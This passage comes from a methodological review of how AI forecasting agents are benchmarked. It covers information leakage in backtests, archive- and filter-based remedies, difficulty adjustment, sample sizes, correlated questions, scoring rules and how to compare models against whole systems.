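These questions were chosen because their search results leaked the outcome, so leaks would improve the average score across a whole backtest by less. As a rough guide, if leaks improved the score by 0.134 on 41% of questions and not at all on the rest, the overall gain would be 0.055. That is nearly twice the gap in score between Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system and the human crowd.

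The pages without later information barely helped the model, which is surprising because search helps a lot in other tests. The model received about 74 of these pages per question on average, and much of their text may have been irrelevant.

### The superhuman claim of 2024

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, made the best-known claim based on such a backtest. Its September 2024 report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, by Phan, Khoja and colleagues, presented a forecasting program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that had matched the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd on past questions. El Lahib and colleagues list the report among the studies that relied on date-limited search or on pages' stated dates.

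Other researchers disputed the claim within days. Halawi ran the program on a newer set of questions and reported that it did clearly worse than the crowd. Critics also argued that GPT-4o contained information about events after its stated training cutoff and that the search could return pages published after the forecast date.

The rerun doesn't show how much the search contributed to the original result, because the new questions may have been harder and the model's memory may also have helped with the original ones. A comparison with people is especially sensitive to leakage, because the crowd made its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so any leak in the backtest could help only the program.

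### Collecting the pages before the outcome

The most direct remedy is to save the relevant web pages while the question is still open. FutureSearch did this for *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), and agents in later backtests can open only the saved pages. Its 2026 successor, BTF-2, also records the agents' research so that its developers can tell whether a bad forecast came from poor searching or poor judgment.

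A saved page can't acquire later text, but the search ranking can still reveal the outcome. Both versions send the agent's query to today's Google and then drop every result that isn't in the collection. El Lahib and colleagues note that the developers acknowledge this bias. Using today's Google also means that the same query can return different results in different runs.

The other drawback is limited coverage, because an agent can't follow a lead to a relevant page if nobody saved it. FutureSearch also has to choose the questions and collect the pages in advance, as Wang and colleagues point out, so nobody can create a new set for last spring after a new model comes out.

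*ForecastGym* (November 2026) also addresses the ranking of search results. It records what four search providers return while a question is open, and later replays the record to agents in order. Since the searches took place before the outcome, the order of the results can't reflect it. Every run uses the same evidence, so researchers can change the model, the provider or the agent's memory one at a time. However, the agents can't run live searches of their own.

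### Filtering the live web

Other researchers let the agent search today's web and try to remove what it shouldn't see. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the revised paper on the BLF agent, describes four layers of defence:

- The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast date.
- A language model checks the results and removes those that reveal later information.
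- The tools that fetch data series cut them off at the forecast date.
- The agent can't open the sites that resolve the questions.

Murphy then had a second model audit the search results that had passed, and it found later information in 1.5% of them. That is far below the 33% that El Lahib and colleagues found on Google, though the two studies used different search engines, questions and auditors. The risk per question is higher because an agent reads several results. If each result carries an independent 1.5% risk, an agent that reads 20 has a 26% chance of seeing later information. Most such information is probably harmless, but Murphy says the filters don't guarantee that a test is free of it.

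#### A filter that knows the answer

Chai and colleagues' Agentic Time Machine also places a language model between the agent and the web. This model receives the question, the forecast date and the correct answer, and removes anything that carries a later date or that states or strongly implies the answer.

Chai and colleagues tested five models on 61 past questions from FutureX, with and without the filter. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

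| Model | Open web | Filtered web |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 |
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.8 | 22.8 |

One question was about Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. When GPT-5.4 could search the open web, it gave the exact answer, $249.41, in all three runs. With the filter on, it gave $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40, which are plausible forecasts from the previous day's prices.

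Some of the drop comes from losing legitimate evidence. In a hand-checked sample, the filter caught all 41 leaking pages that the agent tried to open but also blocked 14 safe ones. Among search results, it missed 2 of 26 leaks. One of the two had a publication date of April 2019 but named the film *Hoppers* as the box-office leader in March 2026.

Chai and colleagues prefer a filter that blocks too much to one that blocks too little, because an agent can usually find similar evidence elsewhere, while a single leak makes forecasting unnecessary. But what the filter blocks depends on the outcome. Two days before the 2026 Oscar nominations, *Variety* predicted that *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture, and the filter blocked the article because the prediction was correct. If the film had not been nominated, the same article would have been more likely to pass the filter.

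A filter like this tends to remove forecasts that turned out right and keep those that turned out wrong, which can make an agent look worse than it is. It could also reveal the outcome, because the agent gets a message that access is restricted when the filter blocks a page. An agent that had seen the headline could take the message as a sign that the prediction was correct. Chai and colleagues don't report any agent doing this.

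### Replaying an archive step by step

An archive of dated documents also lets researchers ask the same question at several forecast dates and watch the agent respond to new information.

#### Forecast-Dojo

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million news articles from CC-News, a public collection that a web crawler gathers continuously from news sites. The agent forecasts each event on three to ten dates, and each time it can search only articles dated up to that day.

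The weak point is the dating of the articles. Ye, Wang and colleagues dated 59% of them by the publication date in the page's code, 28% by the stated date of the last change, and only 13% by the day the crawler saved the page. If a newspaper published an article in April and rewrote it in June without changing the date, and the crawler saved it in July, an agent forecasting as of April could read the June text. To catch such cases, another model examined the 15 most relevant articles for each event, and the researchers dropped events where it found a leak.

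In a test on 230 events from March to May 2026, search and other research tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models. The improvement grew as events unfolded, while forecasts made without tools stayed about equally poor. This pattern is reassuring because an archive that freely revealed outcomes would have made the early forecasts nearly as good as the late ones. Keeping a notebook from one date to the next cut the agent's research costs by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models, but it improved the scores of only six of the 12 models.

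Ye, Wang and colleagues selected events partly by their outcomes. They removed events for which the market had been almost certain of the right answer throughout, but kept those for which it had been almost certain of a wrong one, if they passed the other filters. The remaining set therefore has a higher share of surprising outcomes than a forecaster would meet in practice.

#### Hindcast

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces news with 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each has an exact time stamp, and the agent sees only those written before the forecast date. Some hindsight may remain, because the archive leaves out posts with low reader scores, and votes can arrive after the forecast date.

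Its selection of questions matters more. The researchers began with 3,427 Polymarket contracts that had resolved Yes or No, 83% of them No. For each contract, a language model searched the archive and rated how strongly the posts supported the winning side. The researchers kept only contracts with strong support and then balanced the answers, which left 216 contracts, about half of them Yes.

An agent that trusts the prevailing view on Reddit will do well on such a set, because the selection removed many cases in which that view was absent or wrong. Hindcast hides later posts from the agent, but the archive still tends to support the correct answers to its questions. The test can show whether a model uses helpful evidence well, but it will overstate how much searching Reddit helps in general.

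Search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine small and medium-sized open models, but it changed many right answers about entertainment to wrong ones. Most of those questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and the models predicted this correctly without search. With search, they wrongly predicted that songs would top the chart because fans were excited about them.

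#### FutureSim

*FutureSim* (2026) moves through a news archive one day at a time, and the agent decides when to advance. Before advancing, it can submit or revise forecasts on many questions. It has to come up with the possible answers itself and assign them probabilities. Forecasting over many days tests whether an agent can manage its time and update its forecasts, which a test with a single forecast date can't measure. However, two agents may revise the same forecast on different days, so their scores are harder to compare than in Forecast-Dojo, which fixes the dates. Wang and colleagues add that FutureSim's questions come from news articles that report outcomes, so the events were chosen after the fact.

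### FABENCH

Wang and colleagues' FABENCH, the source of the GDP question, combines an archive with a screened live web and tests each separately. Its 287 questions cover nine domains and all have a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Language-model agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket.

The archive holds 20.1 million English news pages that the CC-News crawler saved before 1 July, along with 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. Wang and colleagues date each page by the day the crawler saved it, which avoids the dating problem in Forecast-Dojo. The ranking uses only documents in the archive, so later events can't influence it.

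For the live web, Google returns pages dated before 1 July, and the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviews each one before the agent sees it. The reviewer is given the forecast date but not the question or the answer. It removes menus and boxes of related articles, then judges whether the remaining text could have been public by 1 July. A page containing a prediction made in June passes even if the prediction came true. If the page contains later information or its timing is unclear, the agent gets the same error message as for a broken link, so it can't tell that the page was withheld.

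The reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, it reached the same decision on 96%. Only 14 pages passed the first review but failed the second. Both reviews used the same model, though, so they would share any blind spots. The reviewer also does not affect how Google ranks the pages.

#### What search added

Eight models answered the questions in four settings: without search, with the archive, with the screened web, and with both. Scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The last column gives the average number of full pages each model opened per question when it had both sources.

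| Model | No search | Archive | Screened web | Both | Pages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
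| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

Search helped every model in every setting, and access to both sources raised scores by 3.4 points on average. The scores are still low. A forecaster who gave every question a 62% chance, the share that resolved Yes, would have scored 51.5.

Agents with both sources forecast no better than agents with the screened web alone. Wang and colleagues ranked the three forecasts that a model made with search on each question, and the one based on both sources came first, second or third about equally often. The agents seem to have treated the combination as another sample of the same news and failed to pick out the better source.

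Models that read more pages tended to gain more. The rank correlation between pages read and points gained was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. A model's score without search had little to do with its gain. Leaks could explain the correlation, since an agent that opens more pages has more chances to find a leak. But Kimi K3 also read the most and gained the most when it had only the archive. With eight models, the correlation may still reflect other differences between them. GPT-6 Astra gained 3.2 points from the archive while opening fewer than one page for every two questions, so it must have relied mainly on the extracts in the search results.

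Search helped less in earlier runs with a forecast date of 1 March. On 300 Polymarket questions, the archive raised the scores of three models by 0.5 to 2.3 points. On 232 questions written by agents, its effect ranged from a 1.5-point loss to a 0.5-point gain. Those runs used an older version of the system with fewer tool calls, and three of their six models were not in the July test, so the forecast date may not explain the smaller benefit.

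#### What the archive says about leakage

The archive alone gave an average gain of 2.7 points, about four-fifths of the gain from both sources. For GPT-6 Astra, the Brier score fell from 0.209 without search to 0.180 with the archive and 0.173 with both. Most of the gain from search must have come from evidence that a forecaster could have found at the time, because the archive's pages and their ranking can't reflect anything after 1 July.

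The remaining fifth is an upper estimate of what leaks contributed, because some of it may come from useful pages on the live web that the archive lacks. Leaks could still have contributed more than that. When the agent searches both sources, half of each list of results comes from the web, so it sees fewer documents from the archive. The archive may then contribute less, and leaks could make up the difference without raising the total.

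The comparison also can't detect leaks that affect every setting. A model that remembered some outcomes would score better even without search, although the low scores in that setting suggest that none did. The questions are a greater concern. Wang and colleagues disclose that some were written with the outcomes visible, and in five of the nine domains the agents that wrote the questions could search the open web. The choice of Wikipedia articles depended on the questions and their sources, so it may also reflect some hindsight.

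The result applies only to web content that a reviewer has screened, so it doesn't validate studies that relied on a search engine's date limit.

#### Results by domain

The table gives the average gain over no search, in Brier Index points.

| Domain | Questions | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 27 | +3.5 | +6.9 | +6.3 |
| Culture | 16 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +5.4 |
| Weather | 13 | +1.3 | +3.5 | +4.3 |
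| Finance | 77 | +4.5 | +3.9 | +4.3 |
| Health | 24 | +2.3 | +6.2 | +4.0 |
| Economy | 65 | +3.7 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Politics | 33 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Sports | 17 | +1.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

On questions about finance and the economy, agents that searched the archive did at least as well as agents that searched the live web, so there is no sign that leaks raised the live-web scores. News outlets cover scheduled releases closely, and a news archive contains most of what an agent needs.

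The screened web added most over the archive in technology, health and culture, though the difference was statistically significant only in health. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decisive evidence on a drug approval or a product launch is often on a regulator's or company's website, which a news crawler doesn't visit. That is plausible, but owners also tend to update such pages in place, so the archive is least useful for ruling out leaks in these domains.

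Geopolitics was the only domain where search lowered the average score in all three settings. Wang and colleagues think this is because coverage before an event is largely commentary and competing predictions. The loss may also be due to chance, since there were only 15 questions.

#### Three recurring errors

Wang and colleagues counted a question as a failure if the models' average Brier score on it was worse than 0.25, the score a model would get by always answering 0.5. Search turned 41 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. Another 76 questions, about a quarter of the set, were failures both with and without search.

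Search improved the models' forecasts of the Bank of Korea's July decision, in which the bank raised its interest rate. Without search, the models gave a 60% to 83% chance that the bank would hold the rate, because it had done so many times in a row. With search, they found that the last vote had been split and that inflation was rising, and none put the chance of a hold above 30%.

The researchers then read the agents' research on a few of the failures and found three kinds of error:

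- **Preferring a specific rumour to a newer official statement.** India's space agency planned an uncrewed test flight called Gaganyaan G1, and the question was whether it would launch by 15 September. With the archive, no model put the chance above 40%. With the screened web, four models gave between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window from social media, although the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end of the year or later. The flight didn't take place.
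- **Following a consensus that was wrong.** The models gave at least a 72% chance that Disney's *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Every published forecast was too high, and the film took $43.1 million. Better searching wouldn't have helped.
- **Applying good evidence to the wrong case.** Asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September, the models found the long production schedule of a gold coin and concluded that there wasn't time. The Mint released a different coin, worth $1.

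These cases come from only eight questions, so they don't show how common each error is. None of the three examples is about finance, although seven of the 11 questions on which search misled the models were.

### Whether leaks change the ranking

A developer might argue that some leakage is acceptable because it helps every agent, so the better one still ranks first. Chai and colleagues' results partly support this. Their filter cut scores by 25 to 37 points, but only two of the five models, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, swapped places.

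Their filtered scores also correlated strongly with live results (0.92 over 11 runs). But those runs came from only five systems, four of which used GPT-5.4, so they provide fewer than 11 independent comparisons.

Leaks can distort comparisons between agents when some agents find more of them than others. Suppose that 1% of pages give away the answer, and that two agents would both have a Brier score of 0.18 without leaks. The first agent reads one page per question and the second reads nine. The second has about a 9% chance of finding the answer to any question, so its score falls to about 0.164, while the first agent's score barely changes. This puts the second agent 1.7 points ahead on the Brier Index. The top five models on FABENCH are only 1.2 points apart, and the number of pages they read per question ranges from fewer than one to about nine.

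It also fails when one side of the comparison ran live. Murphy backtested BLF against agents that had submitted their forecasts to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known, so only BLF could benefit from a leak. BLF led one of these rivals, Cassi, by 2.4 points. Leaks that gave away roughly one question in six would be enough to produce that lead. Given the 1.5% audit, that many decisive leaks are unlikely, but a smaller number could still account for part of the lead.

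Leaks can also distort choices made during development. A team that uses a leaky backtest to choose between two search services will tend to pick the one that returns more results revealing the outcome, an advantage that disappears when the agent forecasts events that haven't happened yet.

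## Comparing one model with another

Even a test with no leaks can rank two models in the wrong order. One model may have had easier questions, luckier outcomes or a better search tool, or its developer may have taken risks with its forecasts to improve its chance of finishing first. We can conclude from the scores that one model forecasts better than the other only if none of these explains the difference.

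### Easier and harder questions

A forecaster who always forecasts the base rate b of a type of event has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A weak model that answers questions about rare events in a quiet month can therefore get a better raw score than a strong model that answers questions about close elections. This makes raw Brier scores from different periods weak evidence of which model is better.

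The obvious remedy is to compare two models only on questions that both answered. But developers often retire a model before its successor arrives, so the two may never answer the same questions. ForecastBench uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score instead, which Bastani and colleagues describe. For the questions it generates from databases, the adjustment assumes that

score = question effect + forecaster effect + error

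The question effect is large for a hard question. The forecaster effect is large for a poor forecaster, because high Brier scores are bad. Here is an invented case with two models and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.25 | – | 0.17 |
| Model B | – | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Model A has the better raw average, but B did better by 0.09 on question 2, the only one both models answered. If the two forecaster effects must average zero, they are +0.045 for A and −0.045 for B. Subtracting them from the scores gives question effects of 0.045, 0.205 and 0.405. Under the equation, A would have averaged 0.263 on all three questions and B 0.173, so the adjustment puts B ahead.

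In this example, the comparison depends on question 2, where B may just have been lucky. ForecastBench has thousands of questions, and it can compare two models that answered none of the same ones by using other models that share questions with both. Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking becomes less certain as the overlap in questions shrinks.

The equation also assumes that a forecaster is equally good on every date and every type of question. A model's forecasts get worse as its training data ages, and according to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

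Another assumption is that a hard question adds the same amount to every forecaster's score. Dominus tested this on questions from forecasting platforms, for which ForecastBench's main ranking measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price. When that error was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's score rose by only 0.067, rather than the 0.1 the assumption implies. A model that answers many hard questions therefore gets slightly too much credit, though the effect is smaller among the strongest entrants. *An IRT forecasting model* describes a more flexible method, borrowed from educational testing, that estimates both each event's difficulty and how sharply it separates good forecasters from bad ones.

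Even an imperfect adjustment makes the ranking much more accurate. Dominus reports simulations by the benchmark's developers in which the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for the ranking based on raw Brier scores.

Two models' scores on ForecastBench's Brier Index can be compared only if they come from the same day's table. Before converting an adjusted score to the Index, ForecastBench adds the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, and that average rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' Index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over those four months, although they had made their forecasts in 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed.

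### Questions a model did not answer

If skipping a question costs nothing, an agent can improve its average by answering only the questions that suit it. Metaculus runs contests for forecasting agents, which it calls bots, and scores them with a peer score, which compares each bot with the others on the same question. For two forecasters, the score is

100 × ln(A's probability for what happened / B's probability for what happened)

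If A gave 80% to the actual outcome and B gave 60%, A scores about +29 and B about −29. With many forecasters, a score of zero is average and higher is better.

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of these scores, so a skipped question counts as an average performance. In the spring 2026 contest, the bots futuresearch and winstonBot answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus (2026) notes that their average scores would have put both in the top five, but their sums put them 41st and 21st. They may have been very good, or lucky on a small number of questions. Ranking by sum favours bots that answer more questions, whose results depend less on luck.

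But a summed score mixes forecasting skill with reliability. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the developer of one strong bot estimated it had lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. Points lost to a server failure matter to someone who needs a forecast every morning, but they are noise in a comparison of how well models reason.

Scoring only the shared questions removes this noise, but it can also remove a model's worst mistake. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* describes a simple bot running Claude that ranked 40th among the bots in September 2024 but first when Metaculus compared each bot separately with a group of professional forecasters. The bot had lost 383 points on a question the professionals had not answered, by giving a 1% chance to the winner of a music award.

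### How many questions it takes

Suppose two models answer the same questions and A's true advantage is 0.01 on the Brier score. On any one question the difference between their scores could be much larger, in either direction. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01² ≈ 1,760

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally good models would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the advantage if it exists. Detecting an advantage half as large would take four times as many questions.

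The comparison would take far more questions if the models answered different ones. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, separate sets would need about 9,800 questions per model. Sharing questions helps because a surprising outcome worsens both models' scores, and most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The spread of 0.15 is only an example, and it can be much smaller when the two systems are similar. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compares the company's own agent with Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,810 past questions. The agent was better by 0.010, give or take 0.003, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. With that spread, about 330 questions would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.01. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by only 0.0005 in the same test, and telling them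 apart would take more than 130,000 questions if the spread were similar.

Most tests are much smaller. With a spread of 0.15, a benchmark the size of FABENCH (287 questions) can reliably detect only differences of about 0.025 or more, which is more than twice the gap between FABENCH's first and fifth models. In the spring contest, the top ten bots had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, but the 95% confidence intervals were about 8.5 points wide on average. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) concludes that none of the ten stood out from the others.

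#### One election, many questions

All these numbers rest on the assumption that the questions are independent. Ten questions written in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 might cover topics such as tariffs and, in an example from Paleka and colleagues, whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers would depend on who won the presidential election. If model A gave the eventual winner a 60% chance and model B gave 45%, A would be likely to beat B on most of the ten questions, but mainly because it forecast the election better, so its wins would not be independent.

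If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of questions grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The number of questions needed rises from 1,760 to about 4,900, because each group of ten provides only as much information as 3.6 independent questions. With a correlation of 1, each group would provide only as much information as a single question.

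Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so Metaculus gives related questions less weight by a rule of thumb. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

Three questions then count as 1.5, and ten count as 3.1, close to the 3.6 above. Sixty-four questions on which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. When questions are more loosely connected, Metaculus uses judgment to choose the weights and acknowledges that reasonable people could choose different ones.

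Weighting can change a ranking considerably. Partway through the 2024 contest, it moved one bot from 13th to 6th, because three of that bot's worst forecasts were about geomagnetic storms. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

If one event affects most of the questions about the same few months, adding more questions about those months doesn't solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. Each period needs its own forecast date as well as its own resolution dates, so that a particular election is still undecided in only one of them.

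### Gambling for first place

The Brier and logarithmic scores reward honesty when a forecaster wants the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants to finish first has a different incentive. In a simple example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a long list has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. Before the toss, the honest forecast for each event is 1/2. The table compares this forecast with two gambles, using the average logarithmic score per question (lower is better).

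| Forecast for every event | If the chance is 2/3 | If the chance is 1/3 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never ranks first, because one of the gamblers nearly always does better. In the election example, a forecaster gambles by picking a winner and answering every policy question as if that candidate had already won.

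The winner of one forecasting contest about 2022 said they had tried to maximise their chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They also favoured forecasts that few rivals were making, since they would overtake more people if an unusual forecast proved right. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether language models gamble in this way, because their forecasts are not very consistent with one another. A developer could also improve their chance of winning by entering several versions of an agent with different biases and advertising whichever one came first.

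Even without any gambling, the winner of a large contest is probably worse than its score suggests. If 100 equally skilled agents each answer 300 independent questions, and luck gives an agent's score on each question a standard deviation of 0.15, its average score will have a standard deviation of about 0.009. The best of the 100 will on average score about 0.022 better than their common true level, more than twice the advantage that the 1,760 questions were meant to detect. This is called the winner's curse, and the remedy is to test the winner again on questions that weren't used to choose it.

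The same problem affects comparisons of methods. After the spring contest, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026) tested 33 features of about 42 bots for a link with performance. Even if none of the features mattered, one or two would be expected to pass a 5% significance test by chance. The strongest link was with using GPT-5.4, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

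### Scores that favour the wrong forecaster

A test can be large and fair and still use a score that doesn't measure what the user needs. Calibration on its own is a poor guide, as Paleka and colleagues show with the election of a pope. In their example, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. Exactly one of them does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't show which cardinals are more likely to be elected.

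A second forecaster knows something about the Church. They give 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Their calibration is worse than the first forecaster's, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten, and none of the other 95 did. Yet their forecasts are clearly more useful. The Brier score is better for the second forecaster, at 0.0085 against 0.0099, but the gap looks tiny. The gap is much clearer on the logarithmic score, at 0.032 against 0.056.

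The Brier score has a different weakness. Take 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. Forecasting the base rates gives scores of 0.25 on the first set and 0.0475 on the second. Now compare two specialists:

- One predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing special about the even-odds events. The average score is (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125.
- The other knows nothing special about the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the even-odds ones. The average score is (0.15 + 0.0475) / 2, or about 0.10.

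The second specialist wins, and would have won no matter how well the first had forecast the rare events. A government that wants warnings of coups would still prefer the first. On the logarithmic score the two would be almost level, at about 0.35 and 0.34, if the second specialist reached 0.15 with calibrated probabilities that averaged 82% for the correct outcome.

FutureSearch points out that the Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Forecasts of 3% and 0.3% differ about tenfold in odds, which would matter a lot to an insurer. But if the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000009, a difference too small to noticeably affect an average. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together. Reporting results separately for rare and common events would also show which kind a model forecasts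 well.

### Comparing models or whole systems

Many rankings compare complete systems, so it is hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes two entrants that tied for second place on ForecastBench. The tie doesn't show that their models were equally good, because the entrants used them differently. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 some search tools and averaged eight forecasts. The forecasting company Cassi used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in a longer pipeline that wrote sub-questions, filtered the news and reconsidered any forecast far from the market price. That last step alone improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01.

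To compare models, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own in the spring contest. Every bot used the same short prompt and combined five forecasts into each submission, and most used the same news search, so nearly all the differences between the bots were in the model. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort came first, with an average peer score of 11.3 against the other Metaculus bots. The same model scored 4.6 at its standard setting. In all eight such pairs that Metaculus tested, the version that reasoned for longer did better, so a model's name is not enough to identify what was tested.

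A common prompt may also suit some models better than others. FutureSearch ran the same models with the same prompts and questions in both its own scaffold and each developer's agent software. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in its developer's software, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 did not change significantly at high reasoning effort and got worse by 0.007 at maximum effort. A ranking of the two models could therefore depend on the scaffold.

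The average also doesn't show that Opus lost ground on the longer-range questions. At maximum effort, the two scaffolds tied on questions 30 days ahead, but the developer's software did clearly worse at 60 days. It did better on 51% of individual questions but worse overall, because its bad misses were larger.

#### Other differences to control

Search providers seem to matter less than models, but the evidence is weak. Eleven of Metaculus's bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements. The best bot used Perplexity and averaged 3.5 points, while one that used AskNews averaged 3.2, but the confidence interval for the Perplexity bot ran from −2.0 to 9.0. A better search service improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score by 0.004, which is too small a difference for a contest the size of Metaculus's to detect.

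The training cutoff can also decide a comparison. According to Metaculus, accuracy on true-or-false questions in the Daily Oracle benchmark fell by 21.5% over four years as models' training data aged, and search only partly made up for it. A newer model may therefore win because it knows more recent facts. That is useful to someone choosing a model to use today, but it makes it harder for a researcher to compare how well models reason. Giving both models the same articles would reduce this problem. In a backtest, every question has to postdate the later of the two cutoffs.

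The final processing of the forecasts can matter as much as the model. Metaculus applied a recalibration formula to bots' forecasts from two contests, which improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Bastani and colleagues estimated that better models brought the same average gain per year on ForecastBench, although the questions were different. Including a market price in the prompt matters even more. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own test runs with and without the price, and found that including it added a median of 15.7 points on the Brier Index for platform questions.

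Extra runs, longer reasoning and more searching all cost money. Among the prize winners in the autumn 2025 contest, the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question and the bottom half about $0.50. Giving every model the same limit on tool calls doesn't make them do the same amount of research, as the uneven page counts on FABENCH showed. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of twelve benchmark papers, which found that none of the eight about agents reported what the agents cost to run. They recommend publishing accuracy and cost together, alongside those of the best cheap alternative.

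#### Is a good scaffold worth nine months?

Metaculus used the autumn 2025 contest to estimate that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The five best bots with elaborate scaffolds, all running GPT-5, beat Metaculus's simple GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. The best models had been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a gain of 8 points, the middle of that range, equals nearly nine months of progress. The ends of the range give about six and twelve months.

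The simple bot already searched the news and averaged five forecasts, so the estimate measures what an elaborate scaffold adds to a basic one. The estimate may be too high because Metaculus chose the five bots for their results in the same contest, which can favor bots that were lucky (the winner's curse). *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026), the source of the information about how the bots worked, reports 39 responses, 29 of them from prize winners, so it provides little evidence about elaborate scaffolds that failed.

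Others think the figure is too low. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that the estimate was about nine months old by the summer of 2026, and reports that several people in the field thought it understated how much scaffolds had improved since. FutureSearch's lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8 would equal seven or eight months of progress at ForecastBench's yearly rate of improvement. This agrees with Metaculus's figure, but FutureSearch measured the lead on a benchmark it uses for development, and it doesn't disclose what its system contains.

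Metaculus takes the falling rank of its own simple bots as further evidence of better scaffolds. The best of them came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring. But the last two ranks are both just outside the top tenth, so the last drop reflects a larger field. Metaculus also kept its bots unchanged during the spring contest, while other developers could switch to newer models. The best Metaculus bot used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered its survey had used GPT-5.4, so some of the bot's disadvantage came from its older model.

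A scaffold's advantage may not last. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting*, by an entrant in the Metaculus contests, argues that developers of language models tend to build the easy improvements into the models themselves. A scaffold that gives one model a nine-month advantage might then give the next model a much smaller one.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Comparing models by outcomes requires many questions and long waits for answers, so a test that doesn't depend on outcomes is attractive. In a consistency check, researchers ask a model several related questions and look for contradictions. For example, the probability that GDP growth will be at least 0.7% can't exceed the probability that it will be at least 0.5%, and the probabilities of Yes and No must add up to 100%.

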